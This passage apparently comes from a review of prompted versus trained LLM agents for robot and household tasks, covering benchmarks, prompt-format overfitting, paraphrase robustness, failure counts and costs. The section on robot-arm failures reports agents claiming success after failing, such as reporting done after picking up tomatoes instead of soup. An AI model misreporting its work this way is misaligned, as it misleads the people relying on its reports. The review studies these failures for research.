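OpenRUA's agent relied on exact depth readings from a simulator. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have no depth readings, object detector or suggested grasps. These agents control a two-armed robot in 25 simulated tasks, using ordinary colour images and a tool that calculates positions from points the agent selects.

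Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, which produced OpenRUA's main results, succeeded in 45.3% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software reached 73.3%, and the weakest of the nine combinations reached 2.7%. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot never demonstrably reached the right place, which is what one would expect from agents that have trouble judging distance. But the tasks also differ from OpenRUA's, and many need both arms, so the drop from OpenRUA's 91.8% to 45.3% can't all be due to trouble judging distance.

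Lyu and colleagues used one fixed arrangement of objects for each task. Their results therefore show how well agents handle tasks without demonstrations, but not whether agents that succeed would still do so if the objects were rearranged.

Chu and colleagues worked only in simulation, where time stopped while the agent computed its next action, whereas a real freezer door would keep moving. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that prompted control works outside a simulator. Their system used a real arm to put small objects into a bowl or box, and it succeeded in 98% of ordinary trials and 92% of trials in which a person moved something partway through. These tasks are much easier than loading a dishwasher, but the system had no robot demonstrations to learn from and used the same kind of short movement commands as in simulation.

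## Reliability: wording, invalid actions and recurring failures

An agent can fail on a task it has mastered because someone words the request differently. It can also make the same mistake every time, or report success when it has failed. These problems affect prompted and trained agents to different degrees, and a high success rate can hide them.

### Valid actions and correct actions

If a harness has the model score a fixed list of actions, the chosen action will always exist, but it may still be wrong. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated house, where an agent that must put a sports object on a brown table goes to the sink and proposes picking up a sponge. The simulator allows this action, so a validity check would not catch the mistake.

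A model that writes its actions freely has neither guarantee. For agents that write programs, validity is even weaker evidence that an action worked. In one of Chu and colleagues' drawer tasks, the agent's program ran, but the gripper closed on nothing. The agent detected this because it had written the program to print the gap between the fingers, which was 1.9 millimetres.

Singhi and colleagues add a second model, a verifier, to catch valid but wrong actions. At each step the agent proposes 16 candidates, the verifier judges each one five times, and the harness carries out the candidate with the most favourable verdicts. Because recorded demonstrations contain few mistakes, the researchers had a language model write some, such as trying to grab a tennis racket before finding it, and trained the verifier on these.

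A trained 3-billion-weight verifier raised average success over eight groups of household tasks from 65% to 71%. With an untrained copy of the same model as the verifier, average success was 64%. At this size, then, the model needed training to check actions well enough to help. The trained verifier also raised the success of a prompted 72-billion-weight model on another benchmark from 30% to 38%.

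### The same situation in four formats

Aissi and colleagues found that an agent trained with RL can come to depend on the format of its training prompts, which they call prompt overfitting. An agent has overfitted in this sense if it earns significantly more reward with its training format than with another format that contains the information needed to do equally well.

They tested four formats in BabyAI-Text and in TWC, the tidying game, at medium difficulty. The first format lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines, and the second reorders them. The third puts each part between tags, as in a web page's code, and the fourth is written as prose. In TWC the prose version also opens with advice to look for misplaced objects, so it gives the agent slightly more help than the others.

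The models were three versions of Flan-T5, with 78 million to 2.7 billion weights, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) and LLaMA-7B. The researchers trained each one with PPO for 500,000 steps. In TWC, the two smaller Flan-T5 agents had success rates above 90% with the format they were trained on, while the untrained versions reached at most 45%. Success fell by around 30 percentage points when the researchers switched the format to prose, and by a similar amount in BabyAI-Text when they switched it to tags. The table shows the two largest models in TWC, both trained on the first format.

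| Model | First format | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion weights | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| LLaMA-7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

Just reordering the same lines lowered LLaMA-7B's score by 18 points. In one run with the tagged format, the 780-million-parameter agent alternated between two actions four times before continuing the task.

The trained agents were still far better than untrained ones. In TWC, the smallest model's average across all four formats rose from 28% to 80% after training with only one of them. Prompt overfitting therefore removes only part of the benefit of training. A developer who controls the script that writes the prompts may not notice the overfitting until someone updates the script.

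### Teaching a model to ignore the format

To look for a cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the smallest untrained model, prompts describing different situations in the same format had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.38 for prompts describing the same situation in different formats. The vectors reflected the format much more than the content. Training on one format barely changed these numbers.

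Training on all four formats barely changed them either, but it made the agent's success rate consistent across formats, averaging 88% for the smallest model in TWC. An agent can evidently act similarly on two prompts that it represents very differently, so the separation between formats can't fully explain the failures.

Aissi and colleagues' own remedy does bring the vectors together. The harness knows the situation, so it can write the same prompt in every format. During training, an extra term called a contrastive loss compares two distances:

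loss = max(0, d(same situation, two formats) − d(two situations, same format) + 1)

Here d is the squared distance between two of the model's vectors. If d is 3 between the vectors for the same situation in two formats, and 1 between the vectors for two different situations, the loss is 3. The loss is zero when the first distance is at least 1 smaller than the second. The researchers add half the average loss over all pairs of formats to PPO's own loss. The agent acts only on prompts in the first format, so the other formats affect training only through this extra term.

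They then tested the agents in TWC with a fifth format that none of them had seen.

| Model | Trained on all four formats | Trained on one, with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million weights | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million weights | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 66% | 76% |

The gap in the middle row is about as large as the reported spread in the results, so it is weaker evidence than the gaps in the other two. In BabyAI-Text, the 780-million-parameter model did slightly better after ordinary training on all four formats, averaging 85% against 82%. Varying the prompts during training is also simpler and may be good enough for many developers.

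Aissi and colleagues also tested the models with questions. On multiple-choice questions, such as which of a highlighter, crackers, laundry detergent and a cupcake is related to washing clothes, accuracy was 49% before training, 49% after RL with one format, 50% after RL with all four, and 63% with the contrastive loss. On questions about how many objects were in a place, accuracy was 9%, 13%, 25% and 52%, in the same order.

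They conclude that ordinary RL makes only superficial changes and teaches the model little about the environment. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a question is itself an unfamiliar kind of prompt, and an overfitted agent could answer it badly even if it had learned something. Knowing what detergent is for is also common sense rather than a rule of the game. The results do suggest that the agent had trouble using whatever it learned from practice in any other form.

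### Synonyms

Users also change the wording of requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* by rewriting ALFWorld's goals in 29 ways while keeping the tasks and rooms the same. "Put a book in sidetable" might become "may I get a book moved into the sidetable?" or "put a novel in the end table".

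Every model tested lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The last two columns of the table separate paraphrases that keep the object's name from those that replace it with a synonym.

| Agent | Original goals | All paraphrases | Object names kept | Synonyms for objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | 24.2% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% | 73.5% | 10.6% |
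| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% | 89.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24 billion weights), prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% | 76.5% | 44.2% |

GiGPO, which compares single steps across attempts, raised the small model's score by 67 points when objects kept their original names but by only 8 points when synonyms replaced them. A developer who looked only at the results with original names would choose the GiGPO agent over the prompted Mistral model, even though the GiGPO agent usually fails when a user refers to an object by a synonym, such as "novel" for "book".

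The trained agents still recognized synonyms. When Kim and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models the full list of object names, the models matched a synonym to the right name nearly 80% of the time, both before and after RL. Inside the simulated house, however, the agents often saw the right object and left it there. An agent looking for a novel can't tell whether the book it sees is the target, because an object called "novel" might be in the next drawer.

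To fix this, the researchers use a small program outside the model to decide when to replace "novel" with "book" in the instruction. The program uses vectors that represent word meanings to find the closest match among the objects seen so far. It then estimates p, the probability that one more unseen object would be a worse match, and raises p to the power of the number of unexplored places. If p is 0.9, the result is 0.35 with ten drawers left to open and 0.9 with one. The higher the result, the more likely the program is to replace the word.

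With this program, the GiGPO agent's success rate on goals that used synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6% without further training. Immediately replacing the word with the closest match raised that rate to 41.9%, but lowered the rate on goals with the original object names from 89.2% to 62.5%.

A fine-tuned agent can handle some changes of wording well and others badly. Singhi and colleagues' agent succeeded 98% of the time when they rephrased the instruction, but only 59% when the instruction described an object indirectly, as in "a yellow curved fruit". Their verifier raised this to 62%, a gain no larger than the variation between its runs. Most of the verifier's benefit came from tasks with several objects.

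### Renamed commands, and evidence on the other side

Developers may also rename an agent's commands, a change that nearly disabled Carta and colleagues' grid-world agent. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a strict test that renames every action and returns an error message when an agent uses an old name. An agent that repeats a name it learned in training then produces an invalid action, even though it may have chosen the right step.

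Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, report that unfamiliar changes of this kind cut a trained agent's accuracy at calling software functions by nearly 25%. Their remedy resembles the contrastive loss but acts on the agent's action probabilities instead of its internal vectors. It shows the model each training example through two interfaces and penalises the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions. This recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original interface.

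Training doesn't always make a model more sensitive to wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how much performance varied across paraphrases when a model judged the relevance of search results. SFT with a single fixed instruction reduced the variation by about 54 to 71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. It made no reliable difference at 8 billion, where the model was already much steadier before SFT. The results may differ from those in ALFWorld because choosing between two answers is simpler than a household task such as finding a book.

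Choi also found that measured sensitivity to wording can depend on how the model's answer is read. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-weight model seemed more sensitive to wording after SFT when it wrote its answer, but not when the probabilities of the two permitted answers were compared. Aissi and colleagues score a fixed set of actions, whereas most ALFWorld agents write theirs, so sensitivity figures for the two may not be comparable.

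All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so the evidence for frontier agents is indirect. One of Zhou and colleagues' instructions to their four-legged robot began "there are sth on the floor in font of the red ladder", and Claude Fable 5 carried it out correctly. A model that can understand misspelled instructions will probably understand "novel" too. This is a guess based on a few trials, but it would be easy to test by running Kim and colleagues' paraphrases on a frontier model.

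### What went wrong in 413 robot-arm failures

Chu and colleagues went through 413 failed attempts by OpenRUA, their coding agent with Claude Opus 5, and assigned each to one main cause. They didn't test any remedies, so the last column is a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Main cause | Failures | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success condition missing from the instruction | 79 | Drawer not opened far enough | A fuller prompt, or demonstrations |
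| Test contradicts the instruction | 19 | Test checks the wrong pot | A corrected test |
| Time ran out on undocumented machine behaviour | 140 | Freezer door swings shut | Documentation, practice or better hardware |
| Limits of the gripper, base or reach | 75 | Bowl wider than the gripper | A different gripper, or more skilful grasping |
| Agent's own error | 100 | Handle squeezed too hard | Training, or checks in the harness |

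A trained policy can learn an unstated condition from examples. The test for the drawer task requires the drawer to be open at least 140 of a possible 160 millimetres, and the demonstrations open it by a median of 156. A model that imitates them will open it far enough, whereas a prompted agent needs an instruction to open drawers fully.

The contradictory tests show a danger of training on a score. In one task, the agent correctly put the left-hand coffee pot on the stove, 1.2 millimetres from the centre of the burner, but failed because the test checks the other pot. Training with that test as the reward would teach an agent to move the wrong pot.

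Better documentation probably wouldn't have prevented all 140 failures in the largest group. The robot's base has no brake, and in some attempts it slid 15 to 39 centimetres when the arm pushed against something. An agent told this in advance would save time but would still have to write code to hold the robot in place, so a brake would be a better solution.

Written advice didn't always prevent errors either. The workspace documentation warns that squeezing an object too hard can eject it. In one attempt to pass a hammer between hands, the agent measured the handle as 30 millimetres wide, then told each finger to close to 8 millimetres, or 16 in total. When the first hand let go, the hammer shot out of the second. Squeezing too hard caused four of the six failed handovers. A harness could compare the commanded width with the measured one and refuse the command if it is too narrow.

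Of the agent's own errors, 46 concerned control, 27 perception and 27 waiting, such as using up the time limit by repeatedly checking a background job. The waiting errors look easiest to fix, since ordinary software can impose a timeout.

The agent's report is an unreliable guide to whether it succeeded. When asked to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket, it picked up a can of tomatoes instead of the soup, checked that two objects were in the basket and reported that it was done. In LIBERO-PRO, all 59 failures in the first two groups also ended with a claim of completion. Many of those claims were based on reasonable readings of the instruction, but the result, such as a half-open drawer, would still not be what a household robot's owner wanted.

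### Navigation failures

Zhou and colleagues sorted 126 failures that Claude Opus 5.5 made in one run on each of six benchmarks. Of these, 44 occurred in tasks that involved following directions, 63 in searches for objects and 19 in answers to questions about a building. Opus 5.5 also reviewed the records, separately from the navigating agent, and no person independently checked its review, so the counts are approximate.

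The review found that the target had been in view in 39 of the object-search failures. In one case the agent stopped in front of a television that was missing from the benchmark's list of televisions. Seven of the rejected answers to questions were also open to dispute. A better prompt or more training is unlikely to fix such cases.

Among the failures to follow directions, 15 involved a wrong target or route, 15 a wrong stopping place, seven an unfinished search, and seven blocked movement or a similar obstacle. Zhou and colleagues examined the 18 failures on R2R-CE one by one. In 11 of them, the agent matched the directions to the most obvious door or object and never reversed the choice. One route mentioned glass information panes, but the agent stopped at the first glass display case it saw, with 444 of its 500 movements unused.

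In 15 of the 18 failures, the agent said in its closing message that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. An instruction to return to the last junction when in doubt would be easy to try, since many of these runs had plenty of movements left. But it might also send the agent away from correct destinations if the agent expresses the same doubt after succeeding, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often that happens. Training is another option. Robostral Navigate's developers used RL partly to improve recovery from mistakes.

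Other failures call for a sensor, because the movement tool doesn't report collisions. Blocked steps went unreported in 10 of the 18 failures and were the main cause of two. In one of those two, the agent stood at the threshold of the right room for more than 130 movements. A signal that the robot hadn't moved would address this directly, whereas a prompt can only tell the agent to compare its pictures.

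### Thirty-one trials on a four-legged robot

The missing motion signal was a bigger problem on a physical robot. In Zhou and colleagues' 31 hand-picked trials with a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot with one forward-facing camera, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 21, partly succeeded in one and failed in eight. A camera fault ended the remaining trial.

All four requests to report on something succeeded. Doorways were harder, with three successes in six trials. Two of these trials had the same starting point and instruction, which was to go through a door and turn left. In one, the robot walked fully through before turning and reached its target. In the other, it turned as soon as the camera had cleared the opening, and its rear caught on the wall. The agent had no sensor for the part of the body behind the camera.

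In another trial, the agent ordered a turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned by only about 11. The tool reported the turn as complete, so the agent set off in the wrong direction until someone stopped it. Rewording the prompt could not have given the agent the actual angle, but a motion sensor could have if the harness had passed on its reading.

The agent also lost track of things it had seen. When told to turn right after the second pillar, it turned after the third. Zhou and colleagues think such agents need a memory of what they have seen and where. A developer could use the harness to prompt the agent to keep a written tally, or train the model to keep count. The trials don't show which would work better.

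### Variation between runs and between versions

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82.3% success over three runs of the same 100 R2R-CE routes, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. It failed nine routes in all three runs. If every route had the same 17.7% chance of failure each time, the expected number would be about 0.5. A second try can often succeed when an agent fails at random, but it won't help much on these nine routes because the agent has some persistent difficulty with them.

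With training, some of the variation appears between training runs instead of during use. Tan and colleagues' PPO agent without a language model apparently mastered the television task in one training run out of three. A developer can test several trained copies and keep the best. Its weights then stay fixed, and if the agent always takes its most probable action, the same input should produce the same choice.

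A company that sells access to a model can change or withdraw it. The newer versions that Zhou and colleagues tested were usually better, but not at everything. With GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5, success on R2R-CE rose from 46% to 57% when the model ran the loop itself but fell from 49% to 45% inside the fixed SmartWay workflow. GPT-6 Luna answered 58% of the questions about buildings correctly, compared with 67% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Chance could account for either decline, but both are still a good reason to keep a set of test tasks and rerun it before switching a robot to a new version.

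### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. They tested chat models, so their result doesn't show how often training on household tasks has the same effect. Developers should still retest refusals after fine-tuning, along with the skill the training was for.

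Training can also make an agent more careful. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used RL to teach a command-line agent to use no more access than its task requires. On 206 test tasks, the trained agent finished the job safely in 97.63% of attempts, compared with 61.65% for the original model. Its rate stayed at 97.63% when the researchers removed the wording about restricted access from the prompt.

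The agent kept the behaviour without the words that had accompanied it in training, which is the opposite of prompt overfitting. But it had practised exactly this kind of restraint, so its result gives little reason to expect the same of an agent rewarded only for getting the pancake into the microwave.

### Limits outside the model

The failures that Chu and colleagues report include a motion that would have driven the robot's hand below the table top. Their agent sometimes wrote its own safeguards, such as a program that lowers the arm 2 millimetres at a time and stops when the measured force changes by more than 1.5 newtons. But nothing ensured that it would write a safeguard for every risky movement, or write it correctly. Chu and colleagues therefore call for physical robots to have motion limits, collision checks and emergency stops that operate independently of the agent.

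Trained controllers need the same protection, since a VLA that reaches for a missing bottle will reach through whatever is now in the way. The stop also has to be faster than the model. Singhi and colleagues' small agent takes about 3 seconds to choose an action, and 8 seconds with all of its verifier's checks, which is far too slow if a child runs in front of the arm. A separate controller can limit speed and force and cut the power without waiting for the model. It can't tell tomatoes from alphabet soup, so a person or another system still has to check for that kind of error against the user's request.

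## What each approach costs

Fine-tuning puts most of the cost at the start, whereas prompting a large model spreads it over every attempt. With either approach, the developer pays for preparation and then for every decision the model makes, and the robot's owner has to wait for those decisions. When the environment, the task or the underlying model changes, someone has to repeat part of the preparation.

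### Preparing a trained agent

Tan and colleagues ran all their experiments on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. LLaMA-7B fits because they stored each weight in two bytes, which keeps the frozen model to about 13 gigabytes, and because LoRA leaves few weights to train. The agent needed about 10,000 samples to master the tomato salad task and 80,000 for the tomato and lettuce salad.

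PPO without a language model needed more than 500,000 steps to converge on the second salad, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training such an agent from scratch is "far faster and cheaper" than fine-tuning a language model, because a small network needs so little computation per step. In a fast simulator, extra steps take almost no time, so the small network is cheaper to train if it can learn the task. Steps on a physical robot are much slower. If each one took ten seconds, 80,000 steps would take about nine days and 500,000 would take about eight weeks.

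Part of the language model's computation goes to scoring every available action at every step, which means ten phrases in the pancake task. Tan and colleagues say this multiplies the computation and forces them to train on small batches. The model can score the phrases in parallel, so the extra work need not add much delay, and software that reuses the model's work on the observation prompt could avoid some of the computation. But the computation still grows with the number of actions. In Wang and colleagues' VirtualHome scenes, even one action per object would mean scoring about 350 phrases at every step.

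Research also requires many repeated runs. Aissi and colleagues ran their 500,000 training steps with five random seeds, or 2.5 million steps for each combination of model, environment and training method. Their two largest models required so much compute that they used only one environment and one prompt format for them. Someone who needs a single working agent can skip most of these runs, but relying on a single run is risky because results vary.

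*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the project used about 4,000 hours on A100 GPUs to train small agents with help from a larger model. That total includes preliminary experiments and all the methods compared. The main comparison involved more than 100 training runs, so the average run must have taken less than 40 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the whole project would cost about $8,000, and the average run less than $80.

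For a robot arm, people's time may cost more than the computing. Ferchau and colleagues recorded 800 demonstrations on a real arm. Assuming two minutes each, a guess that includes resetting the workbench, the recording alone would take about 27 hours. Nasiriany and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations for each of RoboCasa365's 50 test tasks, which would take more than 800 hours at the same rate. Recording time grows with every new task, and cheaper chips don't reduce it.

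### Preparing a prompt

Optimising a prompt can cost less than $2. Each of Singh and colleagues' rule files cost about $1.60. For ALFWorld, GEPA's search cost $2.10 and SkillOpt's cost $15.90. GEPA was the cheapest of the three on two of the four benchmarks, at $0.74 for spreadsheets and $1.10 for retail customer service. SkillOpt's cost reached $74.70 on the phone-service benchmark because it tests many revisions.

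The $1.60 for writing the rules doesn't include the attempts that the coding agent analyses. Singh and colleagues treat these records as a free by-product, which is reasonable if the agent that produces them is already in use, but a developer who starts from nothing has to pay for them. Fifty text games with a small model are cheap. Fifty robot-arm attempts by OpenRUA would cost about $685, far more than the rules themselves, at the average price that Chu and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5 on long tasks.

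A longer prompt also makes every later call more expensive, because the model processes the prompt each time. On the phone-service benchmark, the agent processed 20.1 million input tokens during testing with SkillOpt's prompt and 11.9 million with GEPA's.

However, good rules can reduce how much the model writes. Singh and colleagues' small model produced about 3,700 output tokens per ALFWorld game with its reasoning mode on. With the rule file and no reasoning, it produced about 800 and won more games. Whether this saves money depends on caching, a discount that vendors give on input the model has recently processed. At Opus 5's list prices, reading a 2,000-token rule file at each of 20 steps would cost $0.20 without caching and $0.02 with it, while producing 2,900 fewer output tokens would save about $0.07.

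### The price of an attempt

Zhou and colleagues recorded the cost and duration of each model's attempts at the R2R-CE navigation routes. The typical (median) attempt cost $0.14 and took 66 seconds with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $0.70 and 3.8 minutes with Opus 5. The averages in the table are higher because some attempts, especially failed ones, are very long. Opus 5.5 made an average of 29 calls when it succeeded and 57 when it failed. The last column shows the average cost divided by the success rate.

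| Model | Success | Calls | Seconds per call | Seconds per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 95 | 4.7 | 446 | $3.01 | $5.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 48 | 3.6 | 170 | $1.03 | $2.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 53 | 6.3 | 332 | $1.27 | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 40 | 5.0 | 202 | $0.68 | $0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 34 | 3.2 | 108 | $0.21 | $0.26 |
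| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.0% | 30 | 4.6 | 141 | $0.14 | $0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 50 | 3.1 | 155 | $0.01 | $0.02 |

At list prices, Sonnet 5 cost 14 times as much per attempt as Opus 5.5 and succeeded far less often, so a model's cost is a poor indicator of its skill.

Much of the sixfold drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 probably comes from the harness, the software around the model, rather than from progress in the model. Opus 5.5 made about a third fewer calls, while the input per call fell by 72%. According to Zhou and colleagues, the amount of input depends on the harness. In an example with 25 calls on the same route, the harness version they used with Opus 5 resent every old image at each call and sent 328,000 tokens in total, while the version they used with Opus 5.5 sent 80,000. A developer may therefore be able to cut the bill substantially without changing the model.

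A small trained component can also lower the cost by reducing the number of calls, even if it adds little to a strong model's success. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 made 41% fewer calls when it could use the trained waypoint predictor, and its average attempt took 38% less time and cost 12% less. Fable 5's cost fell by 60%.

Controlling a robot arm is much more expensive than navigating. The next table shows what Chu and colleagues spent on a group of long LIBERO-PRO tasks. Each row covers 200 attempts. A turn is one response from the model, and the effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

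| Model and effort | Success | Median turns | Median output tokens per turn | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 24.0% | 301 | 512 | $22.40 | $93.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 72.5% | 103 | 1,058 | $13.70 | $18.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 75.0% | 73 | 760 | $8.40 | $11.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 62.5% | 98 | 90 | $11.80 | $19.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 69.0% | 93 | 122 | $10.00 | $14.40 |

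Opus 5 cost about 11 times as much here as on the navigation routes. Sonnet 5 has the lowest price per token of the four models but by far the highest cost per success, because it takes many turns and usually fails. It reached the 500-turn limit in 22% of its attempts and succeeded in none of those.

Most of the money goes on input. Opus 5 typically takes 103 turns and writes 1,058 tokens per turn, or about 109,000 output tokens in total. At list price these cost $2.70, roughly a fifth of the average bill. The rest pays for reading and storing the growing history of instructions, programs and images. This may be why GPT-6 Astra didn't cost more when it reasoned more. At high effort it wrote more per turn but needed slightly fewer turns, and the average attempt cost $1.80 less.

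### When the robot can't wait

Chu and colleagues' simulator pauses while the agent thinks, so an agent can take a minute to write its next program and no object will have moved. Their success rates are therefore little evidence of how well agents would handle tasks in which things change by themselves, such as watching a pot of boiling water.

Opus 5.5 takes 3.2 seconds per call, which is acceptable for walking down a hallway because the robot can stand still until the next instruction arrives. It is far too slow for catching a glass, which falls from a 90-centimetre counter in less than half a second. A newer model may respond faster, but even a tenfold improvement would leave little time to move the arm.

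A coding agent can avoid some of the delay by writing a program that reacts without calling the model. In one of Chu and colleagues' drawer tasks, the agent wrote a program that pulls in short bursts and checks the gripper after each one. It stops if the gap between the fingers falls below 8 millimetres or the drawer no longer moves. Each burst sends 20 commands at a nominal 20 per second, so the check happens about once a second, which is quick enough for a slipping handle. But the agent has to foresee the problem when it writes the program, and anything unexpected still requires another call to the model.

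Training doesn't guarantee speed either, since Singhi and colleagues' small trained agent is about as slow as Opus 5.5. Trained policies are faster when they are small enough to run on or near the robot and output a motion without writing out reasoning first. Such a policy may be the only workable choice for tasks that require quick, continuous corrections, regardless of what a prompted model costs.

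### When training pays for itself

Where either approach is fast enough, the number of attempts matters most. If training costs F, and an attempt costs c_p with a prompted model and c_t with a trained one, the two approaches have cost the same after

N = F / (c_p − c_t)

attempts. As an illustration, let F be $1,000, enough for 500 GPU-hours at $2, and let c_t be $0.01. With Opus 5.5's median cost of $0.14, N is about 7,700. A long series of attempts costs the average per attempt, though, so $0.21 is the better figure to use, and it lowers N to 5,000. The table repeats the calculation with other average costs and the same illustrative F and c_t.

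| Prompted agent | Average cost per attempt | Attempts before training pays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, long robot-arm tasks | $13.70 | 73 |
| Opus 5, navigation | $1.27 | 794 |
| GPT-5.5, navigation | $1.03 | 980 |
| Opus 5.5, navigation | $0.21 | 5,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, navigation | $0.14 | 7,692 |

Falling prices have greatly increased N, the number of navigation routes needed to recover the $1,000 cost of training. N was about 1,000 when the alternative was GPT-5.5, and is nearly 8,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which also follows directions much better. If the price fell to $0.04 per route, N would be about 33,000, and at $0.01 training would never pay for itself through lower running costs.

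Training is also getting cheaper, which has the opposite effect. If F, c_p and c_t all fell by the same factor, N wouldn't change. The price of computing may fall as fast as the price of prompted models, but the cost of having people record demonstrations probably won't. Training that depends on demonstrations is therefore likely to become less competitive with prompting, except where prompted agents remain very expensive. For the robot-arm tasks, 365 attempts would recover even a $5,000 training cost, provided the trained policy can do the job as well.

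The formula assumes equal success rates, and failures can cost more than the model. Suppose each failure costs an amount L in cleaning up or human help, and the robot tries again with the same chance of success p. If one attempt costs c, the average cost of a success is

(c + (1 − p) × L) / p

Opus 5.5 costs $0.21 per attempt and succeeds 82.3% of the time. A trained navigator is assumed to cost $0.01 per attempt and succeed 72.1% of the time, the published score of Qwen-RobotNav. If failures cost nothing, a success costs $0.26 with the prompted model and about $0.01 with the trained one. The two are equal when each failure costs about $1.40. At $5 per failure, the prompted model is cheaper, at $1.33 per success against $1.95, even before counting the cost of training. The two success rates come from different test conditions, so the exact break-even point means little, but a few minutes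 of a person's time per failure would be enough to reach it.

The task or the model can also change before the savings cover the cost of training. A household robot that runs ten errands a day would take 500 days to reach 5,000 attempts. If its owner remodels the kitchen after a year and the policy needs retraining, the developer has to pay again before recovering the first $1,000. A fleet of 1,000 such robots sharing one policy would reach 5,000 attempts in half a day, but that policy would have to work in all of their homes.

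Prompted agents also have upkeep costs, because they need retesting when the model changes. Running 100 navigation routes with Opus 5.5 costs about $21. The 200 attempts behind Opus 5's row in the robot-arm table cost about $2,740, more than the illustrative training budget. With a trained add-on, moving to a better model means paying for the training again.

### A large model as a temporary teacher

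A developer can also pay for a large model only during training. In SAGE, a method from Bonetta and colleagues, a vision-language model with 27 billion weights teaches a small image-processing network. The small network queries the larger model when its confidence is low and otherwise acts on its own.

SAGE measures confidence by the entropy of the network's policy, which is high when many actions seem about equally good:

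H = −Σ π(a|s) × ln π(a|s)

It divides H by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of actions, so the result lies between 0 and 1. In most of the environments, when the result is above 0.75, the teacher chooses the action and the agent carries it out. With four actions, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68, so the network chooses the action without the teacher. Probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give 0.79, so the teacher chooses.

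PPO then updates the network on the actions it chose itself, while the network learns from the teacher's actions by imitation, because PPO assumes that the agent's own policy selected the action. The critic learns from both, so the agent still learns which situations are valuable from successes that the teacher made possible. When Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation step, performance collapsed in nearly every environment, even though the agent still followed the teacher's advice during training. Giving more weight to advice that led to better results did not consistently help.

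In six small games and grid worlds, the network queried the teacher on 1.2% to 13.3% of its 100,000 training steps. In ALFWorld, it queried the teacher on 26.9% of about 40,000 steps, or roughly 10,000 calls. At Opus 5.5's average of about 0.6 cents per navigation call, those calls would cost around $60, about as much as having Opus 5.5 navigate 300 routes. After training, the network makes no more calls to the teacher.

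The student can surpass its teacher. One game requires picking the card that matches another card's suit five times in a row. The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, never managed this in the tests when it played alone, but its student reached a perfect score in all three training runs. A teacher that is right half the time has a 3% chance of getting all five choices right, but its correct choices can lead the student to a reward that random play would rarely find.

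Results elsewhere were mixed. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch an object, the teacher alone had an average return of 0.310 and its student only 0.122. When the agent had to cross a room with lava, PPO without a teacher reached 0.945 and SAGE 0.688, so the teacher's advice lowered the return. In ALFWorld, SAGE averaged 0.150, compared with 0.111 for PPO alone and 0.108 for the teacher, but 0.150 is still far too low for a useful household robot.

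A teacher model's own score is a poor predictor of how well its student will learn. In an arithmetic card game, Gemma 3-27B did much worse than Qwen when playing alone, but only Gemma's student learned to solve the game. So a developer may need to try several teachers, which adds to the cost of training.

SAGE has so far worked only with lists of separate actions. In preliminary tests, Bonetta and colleagues found that current vision-language models were poor at giving exact numbers for forces or speeds. They suggest prompting the large model for intermediate goals instead, or using a vision-language-action model as the teacher for continuous movement.
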